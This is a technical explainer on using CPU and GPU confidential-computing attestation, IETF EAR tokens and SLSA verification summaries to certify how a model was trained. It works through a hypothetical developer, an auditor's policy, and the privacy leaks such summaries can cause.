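NVIDIA supplies the GPUs' signing keys, reference values and revocation data whichever option D chooses, so a local verifier makes only the comparison independently. But the choice affects how much NVIDIA learns about D. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities to provide attestation and for security and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. Local appraisal reduces this exposure, but a request for reference values still reveals a driver or firmware version.

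### Evidence from many GPUs

The three hardware generations differ in how many GPUs can share one protected environment.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one machine | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one machine | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Within a single security domain |

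On Hopper, NVIDIA left NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. In this mode the switches also produce evidence, so a Hopper version of D's cluster would add 512 switch reports to each round. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, all the GPUs in a machine must belong to one confidential virtual machine. That list, for NVIDIA's confidential-container software, doesn't include Rubin yet, although NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production.

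D's cluster therefore consists of 128 separate virtual machines, and no single hardware signature covers them all, so D's software has to link them. For example, each virtual machine could generate a key pair and put the digest of the public key in its quote's report data. The machines could then check one another's quotes and use these keys to encrypt and authenticate their traffic. Without such a link, D could present quotes from 128 machines running the expected software and do part of the training elsewhere. In a talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA say the industry has yet to solve how to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay evidence from another device or substitute a component.

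The draft by Kostal and colleagues has a field for whether the components are provably bound to each other, but its assumptions don't suit training. It assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over connections such as NVLink, but GPUs training a model together constantly exchange gradients, the computed corrections to the weights. It also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the start, but in a cluster of 1,024 GPUs some will probably fail during a long run, and each replacement requires a new attestation.

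NVIDIA's published figures on how much confidential mode reduces throughput are for running a finished model. On eight-GPU B300 hardware, the reduction was 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. Training exchanges far more data between GPUs, so these figures may not apply to it.

### From the training image to the weights

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A quote from the first minute of D's run can't mention weights that don't exist yet, so the training software has to create the link. One way to do this is as follows:

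1. D fixes the training image, and the verifier registers its digest.
2. The image starts on each machine. Software in the TEE generates a signing key and puts a digest of the public key and the verifier's nonce in the report data.
3. The training program computes the digest of each dataset file as it reads the file.
4. At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the program computes the checkpoint's digest. It signs a record that contains this digest, the digests of the data and the digest of the previous record.
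5. The last record contains the digest of the finished weights, which anyone can compare with the files that D delivers.

If the run stops and resumes on a new virtual machine, the new machine has a new key. Its first record must identify the checkpoint it resumed from, and the program must check that checkpoint's digest before loading it. Otherwise D could swap in different weights during the interruption. D can also collect fresh quotes and reports at each checkpoint to show that the registers still have the expected values, but 30 checkpoints would produce 30,720 GPU reports.

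The hardware shows which software holds the signing key. It doesn't check the records signed with that key, so they are only as reliable as that software.

### What D would want to withhold

Much of this evidence is useful to competitors or attackers.

| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Device identifiers and certificates | Which physical machines D uses, and whether two models came from the same ones |
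| Number of quotes and reports | The size of the cluster and, with the start and end times, roughly how much computing power D used |
| Driver, firmware and security versions | Which known flaws D has not yet patched |
| Dataset digests | Whether D used a particular file, to anyone who has a copy of it |
| Digest of the training image | Whether D used the same software for several models |

Replacing sensitive values with digests doesn't always hide them. Tan and colleagues propose signed training claims that contain hashes of the main settings and the accelerator and driver versions. But NVIDIA publishes its driver versions, so an outsider could hash each one and look for a match, unless D adds a secret random value before hashing.

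### What the evidence can and cannot establish

If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips, with approved firmware and debugging off, started a particular image after the verifier chose its nonce. If the software in that image keeps the checkpoint records properly, the verifier can also conclude that it read files with certain digests and produced weights with a certain digest. This evidence is much stronger than D's word alone, but it doesn't establish several things a customer might care about.

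A digest identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether the data was lawful or accurate. For example, it doesn't show whether D had a licence for the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make a similar point about trusted computing in general, which can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website but not that the report is correct.

A matching measurement also does not show what the code does. To find out, the verifier has to examine the source code, build the image from it and compare the digests, or rely on someone who has done so. Even if the code is not malicious, an attacker might exploit a bug in it a week into the run without changing the start-up measurements.

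The evidence also can't rule out later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuned weights have a different digest, so a hospital that receives the files would notice the mismatch, but a customer who uses the model through D's website never sees the files and couldn't tell. If the run began from an existing model, that model needs its own evidence, since D could have trained it on the data that D now claims to avoid.

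Confidential computing usually protects a customer from whoever operates the machines, but here the operator is D, whose claims are in question. D has physical access to the machines for the whole run, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's design does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. The evidence is therefore stronger if D rents the machines from a cloud company that has no interest in helping D cheat.

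### Research prototypes

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system built at Intel Labs that does much of the record-keeping described above. The system runs the training pipeline in a TDX virtual machine. A separate program alongside it computes digests of all inputs and outputs, and signs a record with a key generated in the TEE. Each record includes the digests of its inputs' records, so the records form a chain from the raw data to the finished model. Atlas stores them in an append-only log based on Sigstore's Rekor, so nobody can change them later without being detected. A verification service then checks the signatures, the digests, the hardware evidence and the chain.

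The team tested Atlas on a search-ranking model and on fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, mostly from generating the records. The team calls these performance tests preliminary, and they are very different from D's run. Atlas had no GPU attestation, and the team left distributed training for future work. Atlas also assumes that verifiers are honest.

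Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, take on the harder task of showing that the computation itself followed a rule. The rule is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. At each training step, the program calculates a gradient *g* for each example, shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit *C*, adds random noise *z* to the sum, and divides by the number of examples *B*:

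`clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)`

`update = (sum of clipped g + z) / B`

Noise makes the model worse, so a developer has a reason to leave it out and claim otherwise.

Their design works with ordinary GPUs, which produce no signed reports. The GPUs calculate, clip and add up the gradients. The CPU's TEE keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise, and recalculates a random sample of the GPUs' work. On language-model tasks, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on GPUs. Doing everything in the CPU's TEE was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower.

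If the TEE independently checks each step with probability *p*, it catches at least one of *m* falsified steps with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. When *p* is 5%, that probability is about 92% for 50 falsified steps but only 5% for one. Ge and colleagues accept this because attacks on fewer than 50 steps gained little or nothing in their experiments, though they don't claim to have tried every possible attack. Their check also allows for small rounding differences between GPUs and CPUs. A dishonest developer could hide small changes within that tolerance, so the TEE keeps a running total of the differences it finds and limits how large the total can get.

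For D, this approach would replace the 1,024 GPU reports with spot checks by the 128 CPUs, if it works at that scale. It would certify only the privacy rule, and D would still need other evidence about where the data came from.

Tan and colleagues propose signed claims that would cover more of the run, but without hardware attestation. The accelerator type is whatever the signer enters, though a GPU report could support it.

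## How a verifier turns GPU evidence into a summary

Suppose D hires Northgate, the audit firm from the Larkbase example, to check its training run. The run lasts from 1 July to 29 September 2026, and D saves a checkpoint every three days. D collects evidence at the start and at each of the 30 checkpoints, and each of these 31 rounds produces 128 CPU quotes and 1,024 GPU reports. Northgate has to reduce these 35,712 signed items, along with the checkpoint records and the training provenance, to one short VSA.

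Northgate carries out two kinds of appraisal. In the hardware appraisal, it compares the quotes and reports with reference values and records its findings about each machine in an attestation result. In the training appraisal, it compares those results, the checkpoint records and the provenance with its policy for training runs, and then signs a VSA about the weights. The training appraisal happens once, at the end. The hardware appraisal happens 31 times during the run, because Northgate has to choose a new nonce for each round, so D has to hire Northgate before training starts. Northgate could appraise archived evidence later, but without its own nonces it would have less reason to believe the dates.

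D can't simply give its customers the attestation results, because they describe servers, may expire within hours and are meant for live connections. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, requires a machine that presents a stored result to add its own signature over the verifier's, so a scrapped machine can't present one.

### The EAR format for attestation results

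Chip makers describe their hardware in different ways, so the IETF is working on a common format that spares relying parties from learning each vendor's vocabulary. Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define it as a signed token called an EAR, which builds on a more general format, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). Northgate could issue one EAR per machine and round. This one covers the first machine at the start of the run, with shortened nonces and only one of the eight GPU entries:

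```json
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
  "iat": 1782896400,
  "exp": 1782925200,
  "ear_verifier_id": {
    "developer": "https://northgate.example",
    "build": "hardware-appraiser 2.3.0"
  },
  "ear_status": "affirming",
  "submods": {
    "cpu": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "configuration": 2, "executables": 3,
        "hardware": 2, "runtime-opaque": 2
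      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["https://northgate.example/tdx/7"],
      "eat_nonce": "q83vEjRWeJA="
    },
    "gpu-0": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "configuration": 2, "hardware": 2
      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["https://northgate.example/b200/4"],
      "eat_nonce": "q83vEjRWeJA="
    }
  }
}
```

The `submods` field has one entry for each attester that Northgate appraises separately. Here it has nine, one for the virtual machine on the CPU and eight for the GPUs. An optional topology field records which GPUs belong to which CPU.

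Each entry has a status in one of four tiers. "Affirming" means the verifier reports that the attester is trustworthy, "warning" means it reports concerns, "contraindicated" means it reports that the attester is untrustworthy, and "none" means it makes no assertion. The overall status can't be better than the worst entry, so if one GPU has a warning, the whole machine's status is "warning" at best.

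The `iat` and `exp` values are the times of issue and expiry, here eight hours apart. Expiry is optional, and so are the policy identifiers, which list the policies in the order the verifier applied them.

An EAR can contain two kinds of nonce. The nonce inside an entry comes from the evidence and shows that the evidence is fresh. A nonce at the top level comes from whoever requested the result and shows that the result is fresh. Northgate needs only the nonces from the evidence because it produces the results for its own use.

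Another optional field, `ear_raw_evidence`, holds the complete quotes and reports for auditors or a further verifier. Fossati and colleagues recommend that software be able to redact or remove any claims that affect privacy. They also describe an extension by Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, that holds a public key the verifier has found to be genuine. Northgate would need a similar extension in the training appraisal to check that the key used for the checkpoint records belongs to an attested machine.

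The EAR format is unfinished. The draft's security section contains only the words "TODO Security", and Project Veraison's EAR libraries are at the alpha or pre-alpha stage. IETF drafts expire after six months. Version 04 of the EAR draft expired on 27 November 2026, apparently without a successor. The draft by Voit and colleagues, which EAR depends on, had expired eight days earlier.

### The trustworthiness vector

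The status of each entry summarises a "trustworthiness vector", a set of up to eight claims. Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, and its range determines the tier. Standard values from 2 to 31 are affirming, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 and above are contraindicated. The values −1, 0 and 1 belong to the tier "none", and the remaining negative numbers are for reasons that verifiers define themselves. For D's machines, the eight claims from Voit and colleagues might look like this:

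| Claim | Subject | What Northgate could report |
|---|---|---|
| `instance-identity` | Whether the verifier recognises this particular machine | 2, if D registered its machines beforehand |
| `configuration` | Settings that expose known vulnerabilities | 2 (approved configuration) |
| `executables` | Software in memory | 3 for the CPU, nothing for the GPUs |
| `file-system` | Files in certain directories | Nothing |
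| `hardware` | Whether chips and firmware are genuine | 2, or 32 if they have known flaws |
| `runtime-opaque` | Whether the host can see into memory | 2 for the virtual machine |
| `storage-opaque` | Encryption of stored secrets | Nothing, unless the image encrypts them |
| `sourced-data` | Integrity of data from other systems | 32 (unattested sources) |

For `executables`, a value of 3 means that the machine loaded only approved software while booting. A value of 2 extends this to everything loaded afterwards. A quote from the start of the run can support only a value of 3. The GPUs get no `executables` value because their reports don't cover the program that D runs on them.

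The `sourced-data` claim gives verifiers an incentive to leave it out. It is affirming only if all the essential data came from other attested machines with clean results. Ordinary datasets don't meet that condition, so a verifier that reports the claim has to give a warning, which lowers the machine's status. A verifier that omits the claim can still report "affirming", even though its result is less informative.

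Missing claims can mislead in another way. In one example from Fossati and colleagues, a virtual machine has the status "affirming" without any claim about its software. They explain that a verifier may lack reference values for that software, in which case the relying party has to complete the appraisal. A training policy that required only "affirming" would therefore accept D's machines even if nobody had checked the training image, so the policy has to list the claims it expects and the values it accepts for each.

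Even then, the number reflects the verifier's judgement. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but treat proof of how a verifier reached a particular value as outside the draft's scope.

### What carries over into a VSA

No specification defines how to convert an EAR into a VSA. The closest matches between the fields are these:

| EAR field | Closest VSA field | Difference |
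|---|---|---|
| `ear_status` | `verificationResult` | Two values instead of four |
| Trustworthiness vector | None | A custom level can represent a set of minimum values |
| `submods` | None | The VSA's subject is the weights |
| `ear_appraisal_policy_ids` | `policy` | One policy instead of a list, but with room for its digest |
| `eat_nonce` (both kinds) | None | The recipient can't check the freshness of the evidence |
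| `iat` | `timeVerified` | Optional in a VSA, and records the training appraisal |
| `exp` | None | The recipient can set its own maximum age |
| `ear_raw_evidence` | None | `inputAttestations` can hold addresses and digests but not contents |
| `ear_verifier_id` | `verifier.id` and `verifier.version` | The EAR identifies the software and its developer |
| `ear_device_topology` | None | |

An EAR names the organisation responsible for the verifier's software, while a VSA names the party whose judgement the customer relies on. In the draft's sample EARs, the named organisation is Project Veraison, whose software anyone can run. So Northgate shouldn't copy the developer's name into `verifier.id` when it converts an EAR produced by someone else's software.

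The biggest loss is that a VSA always omits the vector and merges the status tiers. Fossati and colleagues let the requester ask for an EAR without a vector, but they advise against it because the result is less informative. Northgate must decide in its policy whether a warning counts as a pass. If everything short of "affirming" fails, FAILED could mean that a machine was compromised, that Northgate couldn't interpret part of the evidence, or that Northgate's own software crashed. The checking program in a guest post published by SLSA (2025) also reports FAILED when the policy has expired.

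An EAR doesn't contain values for the VSA's `subject` or `resourceUri`, so Northgate has to get them from the checkpoint records and the provenance.

### SLSA's draft Build Environment track

The closest precedent for a VSA about hardware evidence is the Build Environment track in SLSA's published working draft. At level 2, a platform must get a signed quote from a machine before giving it a customer's build. The platform must also compare the measurements with reference values and distribute a signed attestation of the outcome. The draft suggests using a VSA for this attestation. Level 3 adds the same procedure for the host's own software, with a quote from trusted hardware.

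If the producer of the machine's boot image can't disclose the image's full provenance, it must distribute a VSA instead. D's position is similar, but it concerns the finished product rather than the boot image.

The draft also includes a link like the one between D's quotes and its checkpoint records. The build agent, a program that the platform runs inside the virtual machine, signs a statement that ties the machine's quote to the identifier of a specific build.

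Even so, the draft doesn't suit D's run very well. It assigns each build to one environment, and its section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO". At levels 2 and 3, it also requires trust in the control plane, the software that assigns builds to machines, because the control plane checks the quotes. In D's own data centre the control plane belongs to D, so D would be checking its own evidence. Platforms may let customers use a third-party verifier, but according to the draft, the control plane must still be trusted as long as it has back-door access to the machine, and it also supplies the build's inputs. For a training run, those inputs could include the settings and the list of datasets. The draft's overview nevertheless lists tampering through the control plane as the threat that level 2 addresses.

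Newer text hasn't settled these questions. A proposed revision, on an SLSA preview site by April 2026, drops the heading about distributed builds and treats both the control plane and the build agent as trusted at every level. It also replaces the VSA with another format, the Simple Verification Result. If SLSA adopts the revision, the VSA will lose its best precedent. At level 3, the platform would include the results of its checks in the finished build's provenance, which would be useful for training. SLSA has also previewed another rewrite, which still contains template placeholders. Neither version appears to have replaced the published draft.

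### A VSA for D's model

SLSA 1.2 has no level for model training, so Northgate has to define its own. Its policy has six rules:

1. The cluster consists of genuine confidential GPUs and CPUs with debugging off.
2. The hardware's attestation results are "affirming".
3. The cluster runs the registered training image.
4. The evidence contains Northgate's nonce.
5. Signed checkpoint records connect the training data with the weights.
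6. The datasets in those records match the list in the provenance.

In October, Northgate concludes that the run meets all six rules and signs this statement, again with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "d-medical-1.0.tar",
    "digest": {"sha256": "a91c..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/verification_summary/v1",
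  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {
      "id": "https://northgate.example/training-audits",
      "version": {
        "hardware-appraiser": "2.3.0",
        "training-appraiser": "1.4.2"
      }
    },
    "timeVerified": "2026-10-12T14:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "https://d.example/models/d-medical-1.0.tar",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "https://northgate.example/confidential-training",
      "digest": {"sha256": "e37b..."}
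    },
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": [
      "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED",
      "NORTHGATE_CONFIDENTIAL_TRAINING"
    ],
    "slsaVersion": "1.2",
    "https://northgate.example/exceptions":
      "No evidence from 16 GPUs in rounds 5 to 8"
  }
}
```

The statement follows SLSA's rules for custom levels and extension fields. Northgate leaves out `dependencyLevels` because it makes no claim about the security of D's datasets as dependencies. It also leaves out `inputAttestations`, because a complete list would need 3,968 entries for the EARs alone. It could list a single signed index of them instead, but SLSA's maintainers don't specify whether an index would count as complete.

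### What PASSED leaves open

The six rules require much less than training the model from start to finish on attested GPUs with the datasets D listed, but a hospital that reads this summary will probably conclude that D did all of this.

Rules 1 and 2 don't specify how many GPUs need an affirming result. If 95% is enough, 973 GPUs have to pass and the other 51, more than six machines' worth, are unconstrained. Requiring most GPUs to pass therefore gives only a weak guarantee, because even one unattested machine could feed manipulated gradients into the shared weights.

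Requiring all reports to pass can cause an honest run to fail, however. If each report has a small, independent chance *q* of going missing or failing for a harmless reason, the chance that all *n* reports pass is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Over 31 rounds, *n* is 31,744. If *q* is one in 10,000, an honest run has only about a 4% chance of passing. A workable rule has to allow for such faults without accepting work from unattested machines. For example, it could require D to remove a machine that fails and repeat the work since the last good checkpoint.

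Rule 4 doesn't specify which rounds count. A verifier that checks only the first round examines 1,024 of the 31,744 GPU reports and gets no direct evidence about the machines over the next 90 days. The checkpoint records fill part of this gap. If D restarted a machine with a different image, the machine would have a new key, and a verifier that matched the key in every record to a quote would notice. It wouldn't notice if someone had reset a GPU with confidential mode off, but the later GPU reports would reveal that.

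Rule 5 could refer to the last checkpoint record or to all 30. The links between the records help only if the verifier obtains the earlier ones and checks them. If it reads only the last record, D could train a model elsewhere, load it into the approved program and continue for three days without being detected. The record of where the program started would reveal this, but the verifier wouldn't have read it.

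Rule 3 has a similar gap. "Registered" might mean that Northgate reviewed the source code and rebuilt the image, or that D sent Northgate a digest.

Imagine that a second audit firm, Eastmoor, adopts the same six rules but interprets them less strictly.

| Question | Northgate | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| How many GPUs must pass? | All that contribute to the run | 95% |
| In which rounds? | The start and every checkpoint | The start |
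| Which checkpoint records? | All 30 | The last |
| Is a "warning" enough? | No | Yes, if D plans an update |
| Who vouches for the image? | Northgate, after a review | D |

Under this strict reading, Northgate would have refused to sign the VSA above because 16 GPUs were missing. If all the evidence is in order, both firms sign a PASSED summary, although Eastmoor may have accepted as few as 973 GPU reports. The seven mandatory checks would give the same outcome for both summaries if the hospital trusts both firms and accepts both of their levels.

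The guest post on SLSA's blog requires that a different verifier, given the same artifact, policy and attestations, be able to produce essentially the same VSA. Northgate and Eastmoor don't meet this requirement because their shared text leaves too much to interpretation. Rules that software can execute would remove most of the disagreement. But the requirement doesn't make two different policies comparable, and only someone with access to D's evidence can repeat the appraisal.

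### Caveats that recipients may never read

The summary for D's model mentions the 16 missing GPUs in an extension field, but the hospital's software will ignore that field if it doesn't recognise it. The hospital's staff might find the note if they opened the file, but automatic checks are meant to make that unnecessary.

EAR has the same limitation. Fossati and colleagues require recipients to ignore unknown claims and forbid extensions from changing the meaning of standard claims. Northgate therefore can't solve the problem by putting the note in the attestation result.

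Northgate could instead change the level, which recipients do check, to NORTHGATE_CONFIDENTIAL_TRAINING_WITH_EXCEPTIONS. A hospital that expects the usual level would then reject the summary, and its staff could decide whether the exceptions matter. Northgate must not list both levels, because the seventh check only tests whether the list contains the expected value, and a summary with both would pass.

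### Defining the level and pinning the policy

The main remedy for ambiguity is a published definition of the level, precise enough that two verifiers would apply it in the same way. The Verified Properties from SLSA are a good model, although none of them concerns training. One, SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED, means that an artifact has provenance from at least two independently operated build platforms, and that the issuer of the VSA trusts both. This short definition settles how many platforms there must be, how they must relate to each other, and who decides whether they are trustworthy. Northgate could rewrite its six rules in the same spirit:

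1. Every CPU and GPU that contributes to the run has an attestation result for the start, or for the moment it joins, and for each later checkpoint while it takes part.
2. Every result is affirming and includes at least `hardware` and `configuration`, plus `executables` and `runtime-opaque` for CPUs. If a result is missing or falls short, D removes the machine and repeats all work since the last checkpoint at which every machine passed.
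3. Every CPU quote matches an image that Northgate has rebuilt from source code it reviewed.
4. Every quote and report contains a nonce that Northgate chose for that round.
5. An unbroken chain of checkpoint records leads from untrained weights to the delivered files, and the key behind each record appears in a quote that passed.
6. The dataset digests in the records and in the provenance are identical, with none missing from either.

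These rules answer the questions in the table, and an outsider who later obtained the evidence could show that Northgate had broken one. The published definition should also state what the rules don't establish, such as whether D had a licence for its data, since a hospital could easily take a phrase like "confidential training" to mean more than it does.

The other remedy is to pin the policy by its digest, which works only if the hospital compares that digest with the digest of the policy it agreed to. But a digest doesn't clarify vague wording, so pinning would not have fixed Northgate's original six rules.

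A pinned policy can leave even its most important thresholds unset. In the guest post's design, a policy may contain blanks that the verifier fills in with parameters when it runs the check, so one policy can serve many projects. If the required share of GPUs were such a parameter, summaries produced with thresholds of 100% and 60% would have the same policy digest. The post's sample VSA records the parameters in a separate file and lists the file's digest under `inputAttestations`, but that field is optional and recipients needn't check it. Northgate should therefore write thresholds into the policy and use parameters only for details specific to D, such as the digest of its training image.

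When Northgate revises the rules, it should change the name of the level, for example by adding a version number. The hospital's software will then reject summaries issued under the new rules until someone at the hospital has read those rules and updated the expected values.

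## What the summary hides and what it still reveals

The hospital that receives the VSA for D's model learns that the weights passed a named policy on 12 October 2026. It doesn't get the 35,712 quotes and reports, the training code or the list of datasets. The VSA therefore lets D keep these secret from the hospital, but not from Northgate, which has all of them.

### The verifier, the relying party and the eavesdropper

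Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an IETF draft from June, separate three points at which information can escape, because each needs different protection. For D, they look like this:

| Who might learn something | What they could see | What protects D |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier, Northgate | Everything it appraises | Limits on what Northgate receives and keeps |
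| The relying party, the hospital | The VSA | The evidence stops at Northgate |
| An eavesdropper | Evidence and results in transit | Encryption |

The VSA limits only what the hospital sees. Northgate needs the same evidence however long its report is. Ounsworth and colleagues accept that a verifier needs detail, so in their view D can constrain and audit the disclosure to Northgate but can't generally remove it.

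*RATS Privacy Framework*, a set of slides by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann for an IETF meeting, is mainly concerned with "coercive" attestation, in which a verifier or relying party demands evidence in order to extract information. In their example, an attacker asks a security device for its firmware version, looks up the known flaws in that version and breaks in. The slides point out that RATS currently has no concept of authorisation to view a claim.

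The VSA also conflicts with one of the draft's rules. Ounsworth and colleagues want results restricted to a particular audience, and they forbid reusing one relying party's result at another unless the policy explicitly permits it. A VSA has no audience field, and D wants to give every customer the same VSA. D should therefore assume that its competitors will read it.

### Limiting what the verifier learns

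D can start by deciding who may appraise its evidence. Under the draft, the machine that produces the evidence, or a program acting for it, keeps a list of trusted verifiers. The list can also specify which kinds of claims each verifier may see. The draft's sensitive categories include device identifiers, vendor information, and "fingerprints", which are combinations of ordinary details that single out one device. D might allow Northgate to see everything and a chip maker's appraisal service to see only the GPU reports.

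Releasing only part of a quote is difficult with current hardware. The chip's signature covers the whole quote, so D can't delete the platform's identifier without invalidating the signature.

D should also encrypt the evidence specifically for Northgate. Connection encryption (TLS) often ends at the edge of a cloud network, and logs and message queues behind that point may store the evidence in readable form. If D encrypts the evidence itself with Northgate's public key, those systems will hold only ciphertext. D must first check that the key belongs to a verifier on its list, or it could encrypt the evidence for the wrong recipient. Ounsworth and colleagues also want the ciphertext tied to the intended verifier and the nonce, so that nobody can redirect or replay it.

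Encryption is most useful when a relying party passes the evidence to the verifier. A regulator running a background check could forward D's encrypted evidence without being able to read it or becoming legally responsible for handling its contents.

Once Northgate has decrypted the evidence, only retention rules can limit what happens to it. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend that verifiers have rules for retention, logging and audits. For example, D's contract could require Northgate to delete the quotes after a year, but nobody can use deleted evidence to settle a dispute or repeat the appraisal. As a compromise, D could keep the archive and Northgate could keep only a digest of it. D then couldn't alter the archive without being noticed, but could still lose it.

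### Digests that confirm a guess

The VSA itself can also leak information. Anyone who can guess the contents of a document listed in `inputAttestations` can hash the guess and look for a match, as with hashed driver versions.

Suppose Northgate keeps D's details in a short, unsigned parameter file and lists the file's digest in this field, as in the sample VSA from the SLSA blog's guest post. A competitor knows the file's layout but not its three values: the number of GPUs (up to 20,000), the GPU model (five candidates) and the number of days between checkpoints (up to 30). A laptop can hash all three million possible files in seconds and find the one that matches the digest.

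A signed attestation is harder to guess if the digest covers the signature, because outsiders can't produce Northgate's signatures. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes the value only as a digest of the attestation data, so it's unclear whether the signature is included. The signature doesn't help if the attestation is public. If a dataset supplier publishes a signed attestation about its data, a competitor can hash it, find the digest in D's VSA and conclude that D uses that supplier. Hiding a supplier's name is one of the reasons SLSA gives for using a VSA.

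The usual remedy is a salt, a random value added to the document before hashing. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an IETF standard, recommends at least 128 random bits and requires a new salt for each item, so that revealing one item doesn't expose the others. The competitor would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible. Northgate can still give the file and its salt to a regulator, who can check them against the digest. Northgate could instead encrypt the document with a fresh random key and hash the ciphertext, which it can then leave at a public address.

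Salts don't hide the number of entries. If Northgate listed all 3,968 EARs, a competitor who knew that it issues one per machine per round could split that number into two factors in only eight ways, one of which is 128 machines and 31 rounds.

Northgate avoided all this by leaving the field out of D's VSA, so the VSA doesn't commit Northgate to any particular evidence. If someone challenged the verdict in 2028, Northgate could produce a more flattering selection of evidence than the one it had used, and the VSA wouldn't expose the switch. If SLSA's maintainers confirmed that an index counts as a complete list, a single salted digest of an index would commit Northgate to the evidence it used and reveal almost nothing.

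### What a policy reveals

Anyone who knows the policy knows which requirements a passing run met. If Northgate publishes the stricter version of its six rules, a PASSED result reveals that D trained from scratch, used confidential GPUs and let Northgate review its source code. D would probably be happy to make all of that public.

A policy written for one customer or product can reveal much more. A URI ending in "oncology-records-consent" suggests that D trained on cancer patients' records, even if nobody can open the policy. Fett and colleagues describe the same problem with issuer names. If a cancer research institute issues only credentials about its cancer registry, anyone who holds one is presumably a patient. The policy identifiers in Northgate's EARs contain "tdx" and "b200", which reveal D's hardware.

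If the policy is secret, the hospital learns only that Northgate approved of something. Someone may also be able to work out the policy from its digest by guessing, if the text follows a known template with one unknown number. D's best option is probably a public policy with general rules, plus a salted file for details that apply only to D.

Caveats can leak information too. D's VSA lists evidence from 16 GPUs as missing in rounds 5 to 8. Readers who know that Northgate collects evidence at the start and at each checkpoint can tell that the run had at least seven checkpoints. A vaguer caveat, such as "some evidence is missing", would have revealed less, but the hospital needs to know how much was missing to judge whether the gap matters.

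### How repeated thresholds expose a number

A single pass against a threshold reveals little about a secret number, but several passes against different thresholds can narrow it to a small range. Suppose D wants to hide how much computation it used. Its 1,024 GPUs ran for 90 days at an average of 9 × 10^14 operations per second each, or about 7.2 × 10^24 operations in total. Customers, insurers and regulators ask about different limits, and Northgate issues a VSA for each. The figures below are in units of 10^24 operations, and the limits are invented.

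| Policy | Result | What a reader of all the summaries so far knows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | PASSED | 0 to 10 |
| At least 1 | PASSED | 1 to 10 |
| At least 5 | PASSED | 5 to 10 |
| Below 8 | PASSED | 5 to 8 |
| At least 7 | PASSED | 7 to 8 |

Each VSA is harmless by itself, but together they place the total between 7 and 8, even though none of them contains the number. A FAILED result would reveal just as much, because failing "below 7" means the same as passing "at least 7".

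Someone who could choose the limits would do even better. If each new threshold splits the remaining range in half, then after *k* thresholds

`remaining width = original width / 2^k`

Starting from 1 to 10, five thresholds leave a range only 0.28 wide.

The competitor can also use the range to estimate how many GPUs D had. If it knows the dates of the run and guesses the average speed correctly, it can work out that one GPU contributes about 7 × 10^21 operations. D must then have had between 1,000 and 1,143 GPUs, which is 125 to 142 machines with eight GPUs each, and it actually had 128 machines.

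Northgate could prevent this by defining fixed bands, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, and certifying only the band for each model. Every recipient would get the same answer, however many asked. But other verifiers would have to use the same bands. If Northgate certified that a run fell between 1 and 10, and Eastmoor certified that the same run fell between 5 and 50, anyone with both summaries could narrow the range to between 5 and 10. Only D knows about every summary it has requested, so D must track what they reveal together.

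### Identifiers that link releases

Some values show that two releases are related without directly revealing a secret. If two customers receive the same weights, their VSAs must contain the same subject digest, so the customers can tell that they have the same model.

Other links are avoidable. SignPath's summaries, for example, identify the publisher's certificate in `resourceUri`. If D's summaries did the same, and D used one certificate for a medical model and for another model sold under a partner's brand, anyone could see that both models came from the same publisher.

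Identifiers derived from hardware are riskier. Northgate might want to add an extension field with the identifiers of D's machines to show exactly which ones it checked. That would link D's models to one another and, if D rents its machines, perhaps to the models of another developer who rented them earlier. Hashing the identifiers wouldn't help, because the same machine would produce the same hash each time. Ounsworth and colleagues warn that such identifiers also appear in less obvious places, such as the serial numbers and public keys of certificates. Even without such identifiers, a rare combination of issuer, policy and time can act as a fingerprint.

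They recommend giving each recipient who needs an identifier a different one. D's customers don't need any, since they only want to know whether all the machines passed.

### How much detail a result should contain

Two IETF drafts give conflicting advice on how much detail a result should include. Fossati and colleagues advise in the EAR draft against dropping the scores in the trustworthiness vector, because this lowers the quality of the result. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend giving each relying party the least information its policy needs. A company that only wants to know whether a device meets its security baseline should receive something like "baseline satisfied" and an indication of freshness.

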